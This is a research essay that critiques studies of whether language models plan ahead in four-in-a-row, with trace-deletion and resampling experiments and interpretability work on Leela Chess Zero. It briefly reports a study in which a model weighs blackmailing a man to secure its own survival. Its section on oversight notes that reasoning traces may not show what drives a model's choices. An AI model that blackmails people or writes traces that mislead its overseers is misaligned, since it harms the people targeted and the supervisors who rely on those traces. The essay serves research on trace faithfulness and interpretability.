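Testing the fit on more kinds of simulated player would help. One could average over the opponent's replies instead of assuming the worst. Another could work out every reply but write down only a few. If the fit labelled these players myopic, the same label on a language model would not rule out search.

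Simulating behaviour from the winning rule is a further check, because it can show that the rule is wrong even if it fits better than the others. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) fitted the same model to two simulated learners and then simulated behaviour from the fitted settings. The simulations matched one learner's learning curve but not the other's.

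Van Opheusden and colleagues checked their fit to people by letting the fitted program choose moves in the positions their participants had faced. Its choices followed the same patterns as the participants' over the course of a game, such as starting near the centre and spreading outwards. They also showed 30 observers short videos of play by people and by the program, and the observers told them apart only 55.4% of the time.

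One check would be to have the fitted myopic rule choose a move in every position the language model faced, then compare how often the rule and the model complete a four, block a three or allow a double threat. If the model avoided double threats much more often than the rule did, the rule would be missing something that looks like search.

### A different set of features

The five-weight formula comes from a study of people, and language models may use other features of the board. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the fits with 15 generic pattern counts. The myopic rule still fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entries, so the main result does not depend on the original five features.

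The results for the discount rule were less clear. With the original features, γ was close to zero for every entry. With the 15 counts, it stayed above zero for three of them, at 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44. Values this large can change moves. In the small tree with candidates A, B and C, the discount rule switches from A to B when γ passes 2/9, so a player at 0.21 still picks A, while a player at 0.23 picks B, as the full-tree rule does. But a leaf three plies down is weighted by only γ², which is 0.19 for the highest of the three and about 0.05 for the other two. Taken at face value, these fits suggest that the three players give some weight to the opponent's immediate reply and little to anything later.

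The three exceptions come from two networks. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, is an exception at both medium and high effort, which makes a fluke less likely for that network. I would like to know whether the three also write replies to more of their candidates than the other ten do. The weight γ has no effect on a candidate without a reply, so when a model writes few replies, the fit has little data for estimating γ, and a γ of zero is weaker evidence of myopia.

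The nonzero γ values may also be compensating for the scaling factor C, which Chen and colleagues fixed at 1 in the fits with 15 features. In the earlier example, Black chooses between building a three and blocking White's. When C is 1, the threes contribute 0 either way, so they don't affect the myopic rule's choice. If the trace mentions that White could then complete four, any γ above zero tips the choice towards blocking. A model that avoids opposing threes but never backs up a value would then receive a positive γ. This assumes that the new features use the same weights for both sides, as the old ones do. Refitting with C free would show whether the three nonzero values survive, but not why the other ten entries stayed at zero.

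A formula with the wrong features also handicaps the full-tree rule more than the myopic one, because the full-tree rule takes a minimum over replies, which favours replies that the formula scores too low. Suppose several replies to a candidate are equally good and the formula misjudges each by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. With one written reply, the backed-up value is right on average. With two it is too low by 0.56 on average, and with four by 1.03. The full-tree rule will therefore undervalue candidates that the model examined thoroughly, and a model probably examines its favourite most thoroughly. To measure how much this matters, one could generate moves from a searcher with 15 features and fit the five-feature rules to them.

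Missing features can also distort the fit in the opposite direction. Van Opheusden and colleagues considered whether people's growing use of some unlisted feature might appear in their fits as deeper planning. They found no sign of this, but acknowledge that nobody can rule out such features entirely.

### Candidates compared at different depths

The full-tree rule's bias towards candidates without a written reply is probably the most serious problem, because it affects most candidates. To check the judge, Chen and colleagues had an annotator transcribe the trees from 140 traces by hand, ten for each entry. The annotator found 800 candidate moves and 186 replies. Each reply belongs to one candidate, so at least 614 of the 800 candidates had no reply.

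In an invented position that shows what can go wrong, the model writes two candidate moves, D and E, but a reply only to D. E would lose just as much as D if the model wrote a reply to it.

| Candidate | Score right after the move | Score after the opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 0.2 (written in the trace) |
| E | 0.6 | −0.2 (not written) |

D is better than E by 0.4 both right after the move and after the reply. The full-tree rule still picks E, because it compares D's 0.2 with E's 0.6.

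A model could work out both replies inside the network, back up the values correctly, and write down only the first reply. It would then play D about 60% of the time under the softmax. The myopic rule also gives D 60%, so it describes this searching player perfectly, while the full-tree rule gives D 40%. After 100 such turns, the moves would typically be about 2,700 times as probable under the myopic rule as under the full-tree rule. With the scores held fixed, the best-fitting γ would be exactly zero. A fitted γ of zero therefore cannot exclude a model that searches one ply further than it writes.

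The factor C corrects for some of this. The latest version of the paper ties C to the player to move, as the human program does. Right after a candidate move, C therefore enlarges the opponent's patterns, which already lowers the score of an unexamined candidate. After a reply, it enlarges the model's own patterns instead. Let S be the weighted total of the model's patterns, O the opponent's total, and r what the reply adds to O. Leaving out the centre term, which C does not scale,

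score right after the move = S − C·O

score after the reply = C·S − (O + r)

change = (C − 1)(S + O) − r.

With S = 3, O = 2 and r = 1, the score falls from 1 to 0 after the reply if C = 1. If C = 1.2, it stays at 0.6, so the two depths are comparable. But on a fuller board, with S = 6 and O = 4, the score rises from 1.2 to 2.2 after the reply when C = 1.2, and the full-tree rule would favour candidates that have replies. No single value of C balances the depths on both boards, and the bias can go either way depending on C and how full the board is.

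Under the myopic rule, C only sets how much opposing patterns count. Under the full-tree rule, C must also put leaves at different depths on one scale, and the best value for one purpose may not be the best for the other. In the example with D and E, the scores are supposed to include C already, and the remaining drop of 0.8 is the part C did not correct.

The human program also makes uneven comparisons, since it expands one line at a time. But when a reply lowers the value of its top-ranked move, it usually examines the next candidate. The full-tree rule has to choose from the written tree without expanding it further.

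The most direct way to repair the comparison is to complete the tree. For each candidate without a reply, a program scores the board after every legal reply and takes the lowest score. E then gets −0.2, and D ranks first. This adds replies that the model never wrote, so it tests whether the model chooses as if it had looked one ply further, regardless of where that lookahead took place. Penalizing unexamined candidates, suggested earlier as a test of depth harm, is simpler. In this position a penalty of 0.8 gives the right answer, but a fixed penalty has the same weakness as a fixed C.

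The cleanest fix is to use only turns on which every candidate has a written reply, but there may be few of these, since the annotated traces average 5.7 candidates and 1.3 replies. It might be enough to require replies under the two candidates with the best immediate scores. If the myopic rule still fit better on those turns, the evidence for myopia would be much stronger.

### Replies the model left out

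A candidate's value may be too high even when the trace includes a reply to it. The full-tree rule takes the minimum over the replies that the trace mentions, so the value rises if the model left out a strong reply, just as it does if the judge missed one. The human program avoids this because it scores every legal reply before pruning.

How much this matters depends on which replies a model writes down. If it picked them at random from 20 legal replies, the best one it wrote would rank about tenth on average with one reply, seventh with two and fifth with three. Models presumably do better, since they tend to mention squares where the opponent threatens something. Scoring every legal reply, with the formula or with an exact solver late in the game, would show where the written ones rank. At the model's own turns the error goes the other way, because the rule takes a maximum there and an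 unwritten counter-reply can make a line look worse than it is.

The extraction instructions add a more specific gap, because they forbid the judge to carry a reply over from one candidate to another unless the trace repeats it. Suppose a model first scans the board and writes that White wins at (1,3) unless Black blocks, then lists five candidates without mentioning (1,3) again. The remark about (1,3) amounts to a two-ply search of every move that fails to block, but the extracted tree has no reply under any candidate. Both rules then score the position right after each candidate move, and the fit attributes the model's caution to a heavy weight on opposing threes. A second extraction that attached such general threats to every candidate they apply to would show how often this happens.

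The judge's errors are a smaller concern than its falling recall suggested. At depth 4, precision, the share of the judge's moves that the annotator also marked, falls to 0.837, the same as recall, so the judge adds about as many moves as it misses. At depth 2, it found 187 replies and the annotator found 186. Chen and colleagues also tuned the instructions on traces separate from these 140. Missed and added moves still make the leaf scores noisier, but this hurts only the full-tree rule.

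### Verdicts in words

The extracted trees leave out judgements such as "this wins" or "White can block that", so a model that faithfully backed up its own judgements could still appear to ignore them.

In the two rows of seven squares from the discussion of threat counts, the formula adds 8 for the pair of threes that White cannot stop and the same 8 for the pair that White can stop with a single piece. Suppose a trace follows one line to each pattern and writes "this wins" after the first and "White can block both" after the second. The trace then contains the information needed to choose well, but the full-tree rule scores the two lines equally. The human program gives a finished game a fixed value of 10,000 for a win and −10,000 for a loss, but a trace that stops at the verdict never reaches the finished game.

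To test this, a judge could sort the verdict at each leaf into a few grades, from a forced win to a forced loss. The fit would then estimate a value for each grade and pass those values up the tree in place of the formula's. The judge's work is already partly done for the traces of Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, because Chen and colleagues labelled their paragraphs for an experiment in deleting them, and one of the labels marks a verdict that closes a branch.

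The grades would have to come only from the ends of lines. A verdict on the candidate itself, such as "so (2,4) is strongest", nearly states the move, so a rule that used it would predict well whatever the model had done with its search. Even a verdict at the end of a line may have been written to justify a move the model already favoured. Experiments that edit the trace avoid part of this problem because they need no formula for a position's value.

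### Turns that the fit leaves out

Chen and colleagues dropped turns with a single candidate and turns where the chosen move was missing from the tree. The two rules do equally well on those turns, so dropping them cannot have produced the myopic rule's lead. Adding them back would leave the count at 1,236 to 512.

Excluding turns on which the model considered only one move narrows what the result covers. If a model follows its first idea to a forced win and plays it, the turn is dropped, but it would have stayed in the data if that idea had failed and the model had tried another. This removes some of the turns on which lookahead may have worked best.

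Single-candidate turns could be informative if the rules compared the candidate with every other legal move, scoring each of those by the position right after it. Under the full-tree rule, a candidate whose written line ends badly should score lower than some unlisted move. If models regularly play such candidates anyway, that is evidence of myopia that the present analysis discards. If they almost always write a second candidate instead, they are using the line at least to decide whether to keep looking.

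Dropping the turns where the chosen move is missing favours the tree-based rules over the no-tree rule. There are probably few such turns, because the judge counts the final answer as a candidate.

### A checklist for studies of this kind

- **Recovery.** Did the researchers generate moves from each rule and get the right rule back, using as many turns as each model really had? Did the simulated players include searchers that do not fit the full-tree rule exactly?
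- **Simulation.** Does the winning rule, when it chooses moves itself, block, win and blunder as often as the model does?
- **Features.** Does the result hold under another scoring formula? A γ that moves from zero to 0.44 when the features change is not yet a measurement.
- **Depth.** What share of the candidates have a written reply, and which rule wins when all candidates are compared at the same depth?
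- **Replies.** How do the written replies rank among all the legal ones?
- **Verdicts.** Do the model's own judgements at the ends of lines predict its moves better than the formula does?
- **Exclusions.** How many turns did the researchers drop for each reason, and did some models lose many more than others?

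## Removing parts of the trace to see whether the move changes

A rule can predict a model's moves from its trace even if the trace has no effect on them. Suppose a model settles on (2,4) while reading the board, before writing anything. It will probably then list (2,4) among its candidates and describe it favourably in a few sentences. The myopic rule chooses from the written candidates, so it will predict (2,4) more often than the no-tree rule does. But the list and the move both come from the earlier preference, and the model would have played (2,4) without the trace.

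The fit can also mislead in the other direction, making a model that uses its deep lines look myopic. This can happen when the model judges positions in words that the extracted tree leaves out. Editing the trace avoids both problems, at least in principle, because the board stays the same and any change in the move comes from the edit.

### Four edits

Chen and colleagues edited the traces of three reasoning models, including Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. They split each trace at its blank lines and had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph by its role, such as describing the board, analysing a candidate, comparing candidates or announcing the final decision. Claude also recorded which candidate each paragraph belonged to, along with each future move it mentioned and that move's depth. A *branch* is all the text about one candidate and what might follow it.

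If the judge missed even one "I'll play (2,4)", the model could copy its old answer, so the labels have to be accurate. A person annotated 150 paragraphs, 50 from each model, and agreed with the judge on every final-decision paragraph. The judge found 98.2% of the 109 future moves the person marked.

Chen and colleagues then made four versions of each trace:

1. They deleted the final-decision paragraphs and nothing else.
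2. They also deleted the whole branch of the chosen move, and any comparison that mentioned that move.
3. Starting from the second version, they restored the paragraphs that mention only first-ply moves.
4. Starting from the third, they restored the paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies.

They put each edited trace back into the model's input, closed the reasoning and had the model answer in at most 64 tokens, taking the most probable token each time. This left the model no room to work out the deleted lines again. As a control, they made the same deletions in the largest branch that the model had not chosen. They discarded any edit that removed more than 85% of a trace.

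Deleting only the final decision changed between 0.0% and 2.1% of the moves. The table gives the share of moves that changed after the other edits.

| Edit | Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen branch deleted | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Largest unchosen branch deleted instead | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Chosen branch deleted, first-ply paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
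| Reply-only paragraphs restored as well | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace drives the choice of move, and that the deeper lookahead in it has a negligible effect. The first conclusion is well supported. Deleting one branch changed the move on a third to three fifths of turns, while deleting another branch of a similar kind almost never changed it.

The second conclusion rests on much smaller differences. The Qwen percentages require a sample of at least 241 turns, and the rates for the other two models also fit samples of about 240. If that is the sample size, the difference between 4.1% and 3.7% is one move, ten versus nine.

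### Moves that survived the loss of their branch

The chosen move stayed the same on 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of turns after its whole branch was removed. This is hard to reconcile with any rule that picks from the written candidates. Both the myopic rule and the full-tree rule give zero probability to a move that is no longer in the tree, so a model following either rule would have switched every time.

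Text that the edits leave in place could be part of the explanation. The model checks the board for threats in the opening paragraphs, and a remark there that White wins at (1,3) is enough to suggest the block. Many positions also have only one sensible move, which a model would find from the board alone. Or the move may already have been the model's most likely choice before it wrote the trace, in which case the branch was partly a justification for it.

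Deleting the entire trace and having the model answer from the board would help to tell these apart. If Qwen then changed its move on 35% of turns, deleting the chosen branch, which changed the move on 32.0%, would have had nearly the same effect as deleting the whole trace. If it changed its move on 80%, the rest of the trace would also have a large influence on the decision. None of the four edits provides this baseline, and the 85% limit rules it out.

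### What a searching player would have done

A model that searched perfectly would also have kept the same move in most of these tests. In the small tree with candidates A, B and C, a myopic player plays A for its immediate score of 2.0, and a full-tree player plays B because one reply to A scores −3.0. The table shows the move each would play after four deletions.

| Deleted text | Full-tree player, who chose B | Myopic player, who chose A |
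|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | Switches to C | Switches to B |
| Only the replies to the chosen move | Keeps B | Keeps A |
| Everything about the rival (A or B) | Keeps B | Keeps A |
| Only the replies to the rival | Switches to A | Keeps A |

The two players differ only in the last row. Deleting the replies to B makes B a leaf, and its score rises from 0.5 to 1.0, so the full-tree player has even more reason to play it. Replies usually lower a candidate's score, so deleting the replies to a move the player has already chosen will seldom change the player's choice.

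The exceptions are moves that look poor at first and turn out well, such as a sacrifice or the first step of a long forced win. A searching player chooses these moves because of the deep line and would switch without it. Such moves are uncommon in an ordinary game. If they come up on a few turns in a hundred, a change rate of 2.5 to 4.5% is roughly what a searching model would produce.

Many turns may also have had little to delete, since most candidates in the traces have no written reply.

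The experiment includes a counterpart to the last row of the small table. When Chen and colleagues deleted the largest unchosen branch from Qwen's traces and restored its first-ply paragraphs, the move changed on 2.1% of turns. When they also restored the reply-only paragraphs, it changed on 1.7%. This is better evidence of myopia than the results for the chosen branch, because a searching player who had rejected a move because of a strong reply should return to it once the reply is gone. However, the largest unchosen branch may not have looked good before the replies were considered, and the restored paragraphs may still record that the move loses.

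To measure how much this matters, a reanalysis could delete the same nodes from the extracted trees, run the fitted full-tree rule on what remains, and count how often the rule's choice changes. The observed rates would be strong evidence against search if the rule switched on 25% of turns, but no evidence if it switched on 3%.

### Verdicts that outlast the lines behind them

The restored paragraphs raise another problem, inferred from how the edits work. Chen and colleagues did not measure how large it is.

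A trace might have three paragraphs about (2,4). The first proposes the move. The second works out that White has to block at (1,3), Black plays (0,5), and White cannot stop both threats. The third concludes that (2,4) looks very strong. The third version of the trace deletes the second paragraph, because it mentions replies and counter-replies, and restores the other two. The conclusion that (2,4) looks very strong is still in the trace, and the model plays the move.

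That result doesn't show that the deep line went unused. The model may have needed the line to reach its verdict, even if it can choose the same move from the written verdict after the line is removed.

The labelling scheme probably makes this common. The judge's instructions illustrate the closing-verdict label with a sentence about why a move looks strong or weak. A paragraph of that kind often names only the candidate move, so it comes back with the first-ply text, as does a paragraph that compares two candidates without mentioning a reply. A model would sum up its search in paragraphs like these.

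The fourth version does not fix this, because it restores only paragraphs that discuss nothing but the opponent's replies. A paragraph that covers a move, a reply and a counter-reply, like the second one in the example, mixes depths and is never restored. The small drop between the last two rows of results therefore measures the effect of isolated remarks about replies, and gives almost no evidence about the effect of full lines.

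*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on quiz questions, which shows that a hint can still influence a model's answer through the reasoning it produced, even after the hint is removed. The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the hint in its prompt was, for example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B. The researchers picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first few sentences of that trace into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of hinted answers rose as they copied more of the trace, usually gradually and with no single decisive sentence.

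Even with the hint gone, the reasoning it had shaped still pushed the model towards B. A deep line in a board game could similarly bias the sentences written after it. In that case, even deleting the verdict would not remove all of its influence.

It would still be useful to delete the verdicts by restoring only the paragraph that first proposes each candidate, and the labels for this already exist. If the move stayed the same on 96% of turns, the case for myopia would be considerably stronger. If it changed on 20%, the choice of move would depend on the verdicts, and one would have to find out where they come from.

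### The effect of naming a move

Restoring the first-ply paragraphs also restores the name of the move. Once the chosen branch is removed, the trace may not mention (2,4) as a candidate, while the other candidates still have paragraphs. The fall from 32.0% to 4.1% for Qwen could therefore be partly due to the name reappearing, regardless of what the paragraphs conclude about the move.

In chess, naming a move in an explanation has a large effect on how well another model can guess which move was chosen. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini choose moves in endgame puzzles from Lichess and explain them. A second language model then guessed the chosen move from the board and the explanation. In one condition, Parfenova masked every explicit mention of a move. The table shows how often the second model's first guess was right on 50 puzzles, pooled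 over three styles of explanation.

| Given to the second model | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Once the moves were masked, seeing the explanation as well as the board barely helped the guessers predict the move. The full explanations helped a great deal, mostly because they contain the move. The low figures partly reflect weak guessers, since Llama returned a usable move only about half the time when it saw the board alone. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 38 to 40% of its own masked moves, but it might have chosen many of them again without any explanation, and the board-only comparison did not include it.

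The masking test can't show whether a written line of play identifies the move, because the line itself consists of moves, so masking the moves deletes the line along with the answer. The test shows only that the move is hard to identify from the surrounding prose, such as comments about active kings and passed pawns.

In a second experiment, Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B assign a probability to every legal move in the 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation in its input. With full explanations, GPT-4.1-mini's move ranked first in 40–60% of puzzles, depending on the explanation's style, up from 8–10%. The correct move did not rank any higher.

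Adding an explanation from a different puzzle made the model less accurate, so it did not ignore irrelevant text. With the brief style, the share of puzzles with the correct move among the top three fell from 42% with the board alone to 26% with the irrelevant explanation. It fell from 40% to 22% with the calculation style and from 36% to 30% with the teaching style, though the last drop could be chance.

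In this study, one model wrote explanations on request and another read them, which differs from a model writing a long trace before its own move. Still, the result suggests another interpretation of the 32 to 60% change rate. Once the chosen branch is removed, most of the remaining text concerns other candidates, which may make the model more likely to choose one of them. The change rate would then reflect both the loss of reasons for the chosen move and the influence of the text about the alternatives.

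A control could separate these effects by inserting a neutral sentence that lists (2,4) among the possible moves, instead of restoring the first-ply paragraphs. If this brought the rate down to about 4%, the trace would serve mainly as a list of candidates, which would fit the finding that breadth predicts winning and depth does not. If the rate stayed near 30%, the content of the first-ply paragraphs would matter.

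### Writing the rest of the trace again

Deleting text from the middle of a finished trace leaves everything after it in place, including the verdicts. Macar and colleagues avoid this with a method they call *resampling*. They cut the trace at some point, discard the rest and have the model write a new ending, repeating this 100 times for each sentence they study.

In four-in-a-row, one would cut the trace just before the first reply to a candidate move and have the model finish it 100 times, recording the move each time. One would then do the same with the trace cut just after the deep line. The model would write any verdict afresh each time. If the deep line matters, the two sets of moves will differ.

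Macar and colleagues measure such a difference as

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ],

where S is the sentence, p is the distribution of final answers, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model plays (2,4) in 80% of endings when it has written the deep line, and in 50% when it has written something else there, with all the other endings going to one rival move. The importance of the line is 0.22. A value of 0.002 would correspond to a shift from about 50% to 47%, too small to detect with 100 endings.

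Forced sequences can produce sentences that *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes as *overdetermined*, meaning that the text before them leaves little choice about what comes next. When Black has a three, nearly every new ending will have White block it, so the new endings resemble the old one and the comparison is uninformative. Counting only the endings in which the sentence at the cut differs in meaning from the original avoids this problem.

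The model may also bring a deleted idea back a few paragraphs later. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to resample before an idea stays away, and call this its *resilience*. They tested this on a scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision (importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The simpler measure, which ignores ideas that come back, had given all types of sentence about the same importance.

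In deletion studies, a step can seem unimportant only because the model wrote it again after it was deleted. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model answer at once, but a model that would normally notice the gap and fill it then has no chance to. Their experiment therefore measures how the model answers from a damaged trace, not how it reasons.

Counting only the endings in which a removed idea doesn't return can also bias the result. The model may never come back to (2,4) because it has rated another move higher, and those endings would show a different move whether or not the deep line was important. Reporting the result with and without this filter would show how much the filter matters.

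Resampling also takes a lot of compute. For 240 turns and two cuts per turn, it requires 48,000 new endings, each perhaps as long as the original trace. A small set of diagnostic positions would reduce the compute and avoid turns on which no edit could change the move.

### Reversing one leaf

The most direct test of minimax backup changes the outcome of one line and keeps the rest of the trace the same. In the small tree, changing the −3.0 under A to 3.0 should make the full-tree player switch from B to A.

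A second edit checks whether the model assumes the worst reply. It leaves the line scoring −3.0 unchanged and raises the other reply to A from 1.0 to 9.0. Under minimax backup, A is still worth −3.0, so the player should stay with B. A player who averages the replies would value A at 3.0 and switch. A player who ignores replies would not react to either edit.

| Edit to a reply to A | Minimax backup | Averaging the replies | Ignoring the replies |
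|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 becomes 3.0 | Switches to A | Switches to A | No change |
| 1.0 becomes 9.0 | Keeps B | Switches to A | No change |

In a real trace, the researcher has to edit words rather than scores, and also remove any later verdict that depends on that line of play. The simplest way is to cut the trace right after the edited outcome and let the model continue.

The edited text may contradict the board. If it wrongly states that White cannot block, a careful model may notice and correct the error, and its unchanged move would wrongly suggest that the leaf had not affected its choice. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from another trace had almost no effect on the blackmail decision. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Handwritten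 sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences.

So a handwritten reversal that fails to change the move is weak evidence of myopia. It is better to let the model write the reversal itself. One can cut the trace just before the verdict on a leaf, resample many times, and sort the endings by whether the model judged the line good or bad. The board and the earlier text are the same in every ending, so a difference in the final moves must come from what the model wrote after the cut. This works only if the model's verdict on the leaf varies between samples. If the verdict is always the same, changing one piece on the board, as in the paired chess positions, works better.

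*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* uses a similar design on a puzzle without an opponent, a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi in which the player moves discs between pegs. Two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss 20b and gpt-oss 120b, each solved about 95% of the tasks at high effort. The models often check their own steps as they work, and the researchers either corrected a mistaken check or corrupted a correct one. They established that these checks have a causal effect.

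The larger of the two models also played in the four-in-a-row tournament, where it looked myopic under the original features. The results are compatible because checking one's own plan and judging an opponent's best reply are different skills. A model could act on a check of its own plan without ever comparing candidate moves by minimax.

### Reading traces for oversight

Chen and colleagues argue that if a model can write a structured search without relying on it to decide, then people who supervise AI systems only by reading their traces may miss the mechanism that drives behaviour. Zhao, Sun and colleagues also question whether a trace is a transparent record of what a model is thinking, including at the moments when the model appears to stop and check itself. The warning is reasonable, but the pruning results support it only in part, because the text about the chosen move had a large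 effect on the decision and anyone reading the trace could have seen that text. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that a model has weighed a danger because it wrote a line in which the danger appears. To find out whether a written consideration affects the decision, a supervisor would have to change it and see whether the decision changes.

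## Look-ahead inside a chess network

When Chen and colleagues deleted everything a model had written about its chosen move, the model still played that move on 40 to 68% of turns. The network may have worked out the move while reading the board, without needing the text. This would require a transformer to look several plies ahead without writing anything, and the best evidence that one can comes from a chess program.

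### A network with one token per square

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a search program with a neural network that guides the search. Several research groups have switched the search off and studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It takes in one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. According to Jenner and colleagues, a bot that plays directly from such a network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

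Each of the 64 squares is a token. The network stores a list of 768 numbers (*activations*) for each square, and every layer updates these lists in two steps. In the *attention* step, each square draws in information from other squares. In the *feed-forward* step, the layer processes each square separately. Every square in Leela can draw on every other, whereas a token in a language model can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. After the last layer, the network scores a move from the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the *target square*). This makes Leela easier to study than a language model, because a researcher can guess where on the board the network keeps information about a move.

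The network learned by imitating the engine's search, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. In each round, the search walks down the tree from the current position, following moves that have done well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, a second output of the network, the *value head*, estimates the result of the game. The search passes this estimate back along the path and averages it into the value of each position, flipping the sign at every ply because one player's gain is the other's loss. The network trains to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave each move.

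Averaging comes closer to minimax backup as the search goes on. In the small tree, the replies to candidate A score −3.0 and 1.0. If the search visits the −3.0 reply nine times as often as the other, the average is −2.6, and it approaches the minimax value of −3.0 as the search concentrates on that reply. Leela's network therefore learned to reproduce the results of something close to minimax backup. It could have done so by working through lines of play or by learning a very large number of patterns.

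### Swapping activations between two boards

Jenner and colleagues looked for lines of play in the network, using their 22,500 or so filtered puzzles. One is the knight sacrifice on g6 from the section on choosing positions, which ends with a rook giving mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should hold something about the rook's move, and the probability of the knight move should depend on it. They tested this with *activation patching*:

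1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability p of the right move.
2. Run it on an altered board that differs by one piece, so that the right move no longer works, and save the activations.
3. Run the puzzle again, but at one square in one layer, substitute the activations from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), have fallen.

A large fall means that the network's choice of the right move depended on information at the patched square. In the early layers, the square with the altered piece matters most, because the two runs start out identical everywhere else. In the last layers, the target square of the first ply (g6 in the example) matters most, because the network reads the move's score from that square.

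In the middle layers, the target square of the third ply stands out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. The gap is convincing because picking the maximum of 61 squares favours the comparison group.

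The network then has to move the information from h4 to g6. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much every square draws from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads, one in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights carried information from the third ply's target square to the first ply's.

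*Ablation* means setting part of a network to zero to see what it contributes. Zeroing that weight lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. The network computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

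Other heads seem to help work out what the third ply would achieve. In 78 of the 360 heads, the weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles whose solutions continue past the third ply, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information flowing out of the third ply's target square, but only through the heads that match the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

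Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to name the third ply's target square. Given the first ply's target square t, the probe scores every square y by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y and h_t are the activations at the two squares, and U, V and c are numbers fitted to 70% of the puzzles. On the remaining puzzles, the highest-scoring square was the right one 92% of the time when the probe read the activations after layer 12. The same probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the trained network must supply most of the information.

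Together, these results are strong evidence that the network stores a future move and that its choice of current move depends on the stored one. However, the puzzles were favourable cases. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, and in most of them the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on another square, most of the effects were weaker, and zeroing the single L12H12 weight had less effect than zeroing the rest of the head.

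### Longer lines and a second candidate

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies of the solution. The probe became less accurate the further ahead the move was. At the seventh ply it was only slightly better than a probe on a random network, and patching that ply's target square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

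The fifth ply's effect depends on the moves in the line. It is strong when the opponent captures the piece that made the third ply and the solver then moves to a different square. It is almost absent when the opponent moves to a new square and the solver captures there. L12H12 also carries information back from later plies, mainly in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that do not.

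It is not obvious why a general search procedure would treat these cases differently. The differences look more like the result of a collection of learned routines, each suited to a common tactical pattern and reused at several depths. However, patching can miss information spread over several squares, so a weak effect does not prove that the network ignores a move. Cruz leaves open whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

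Cruz also tested whether the network represents more than one candidate. The test needed puzzles with two different first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and followed by a single expected line. Only about 600 of some 4 million Lichess puzzles qualified. In a puzzle with lines X and Y, patching the target square of Y's third ply often raised the probability of X's first move, and vice versa. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternative lines.

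The rise is partly arithmetic, because the probabilities have to sum to one. Suppose X and Y each have 45%, and all the other moves share 10%. If patching halves Y's weight and leaves the other weights unchanged, X still rises to 58%. The result shows that Y's first move depends on Y's third, so the network holds two lines at once, but it does not show that the network uses one line to judge the other. L12H12 moved information back along each line separately, with little exchange between them. The groups of puzzles were also small, from 36 to 111 each.

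### Finding the move and then dropping it

A network can represent the winning line and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found this by using the *logit lens* to read out a move after each layer. They removed what later layers would add, kept the later rescaling steps, and passed the result to the network's final scoring step. They then had the resulting players compete against one another.

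| Last layer in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (whole network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers add more than half of the playing strength. The rise begins at about the depth where attention head L12H12 brings information back from future moves, though many other parts of the network change there too.

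Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 23,601 puzzles that the network solves and 8,648 *forgotten puzzles*, in which some earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

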